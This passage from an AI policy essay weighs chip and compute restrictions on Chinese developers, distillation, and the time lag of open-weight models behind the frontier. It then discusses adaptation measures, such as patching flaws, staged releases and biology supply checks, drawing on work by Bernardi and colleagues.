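| Turning V3 into R1 | 512 | 67% |
| Training Olmo 3 | 1,024 | 135% |
| Training V3 | 2,048 | 270% |

A data centre just under the threshold could repeat V3's final run in about five months, compared with the eight weeks it took DeepSeek. A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take the same data centre more than a century. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a company trying to match the frontier, a much smaller one to a company that only wants to repeat R1's post-training, and no obstacle to a criminal group renting a single server.

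Chip restrictions could have a large effect on Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

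A longer gap between releases would also leave Moonshot's newest model further behind the frontier on average. If each model is five months behind when it comes out and the frontier advances steadily, the average lag is eight months with a release every six months and eleven months with a release every twelve. The lag of the best open-weight model overall would grow less, because other companies release models in between. It could grow more if a shortage of chips also made each release weaker.

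Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. In July the White House's Michael Kratsios accused the company of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using more of them in Thailand, probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond. If Kratsios was right, the company got around earlier controls and might get around new ones.

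Companies can also make up for some of the missing chips through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents that found Chinese organisations doing this with American models. Distillation may be getting harder. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, and one of the people who spoke to The Business Times partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models three or four times as large.

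Critics doubt that controls have achieved much so far. A second article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Despite the chip controls, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by less than a year in tests since 2025. But they might have caught up completely without the controls, which had a large loophole while Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. Model release dates in 2027 should better indicate what tighter controls can do.

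A fixed limit will also allow more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year, a data centre under the same threshold could train a model with that ability using a sixth of the compute it needed the year before. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to supervise more and more small customers.

### Spending the delay on defences

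*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions can't be the only response, partly because of that problem. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, by one estimate the paper cites. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to individual citizens, which the paper considers impractical and undesirable.

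They divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on recipes, weights and chips act on the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the later stages, assuming that the capability has already spread:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by keeping staff contact details away from people who send fraudulent emails, or by prosecuting offenders.
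- Defence prevents the use from succeeding. A company can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. A hospital can keep backup power in case hackers disable the grid, and a city can practise restarting it.

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend using frontier models' lead for defence. Defenders benefit from the delay if the best closed models find and repair flaws before widely available models can exploit them. AISI describes the 4 to 7 month lag it measured in hacking as preparation time.

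A four-month lag gives well-run organisations enough time to install a security update, if finding and fixing a flaw takes as long as it did for PHP. Calif found a working attack on PHP in less than two weeks, and the maintainers took another ten weeks to repair the flaw. That would leave operators about five of the roughly 17 weeks to install the update. A seven-month lag would leave them about 18 weeks.

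Calif began its audit on 30 July, nearly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the repair came out almost two months after GLM-5.3's weights. The lag was long enough for this repair, but the work started too late. Defenders also have thousands of other programs to check and have to choose which to check first.

Defenders also need access to the best closed models for the lag to help them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable for 18 days, which would take up about 15 percent of a four-month lag for anyone relying on them. A company that shares its model with defenders before general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives them extra time. Developers of open-weight models can do something similar by releasing in stages, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend, though two weeks of early access adds little to a lag of several months.

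Other defences take much longer than a software fix. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that no longer gets updates. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. More capable models also keep arriving, so defenders will often face new problems before they have dealt with the old ones.

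### Harms that a warning doesn't prevent

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that, for some harms, attackers have the advantage however much warning people get. A few months' notice doesn't give anyone a way to stop a stranger from making a sexual image of them on a home computer. Police can prosecute the person who made it, and websites can remove copies, but only after the victim has been harmed.

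Biological attacks are the most serious case, because a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before people can receive it. The lag of 4 to 7 months may not apply to biological attacks, because AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, so their argument is compatible with stricter limits where defence is weak. Avoidance can still help with biology, because suppliers of materials and equipment can check who is buying them. Governments can start introducing these checks without waiting for a particular model, and the checks would also work against people using closed models.

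Developers could also remove dangerous biology from a model's training text, which seems to withstand retraining better than safeguards added later. But withholding virology also makes the model less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. A developer could publish the weights of a model trained without this material and offer a fuller version to vetted researchers on its own machines, where it can monitor their use.
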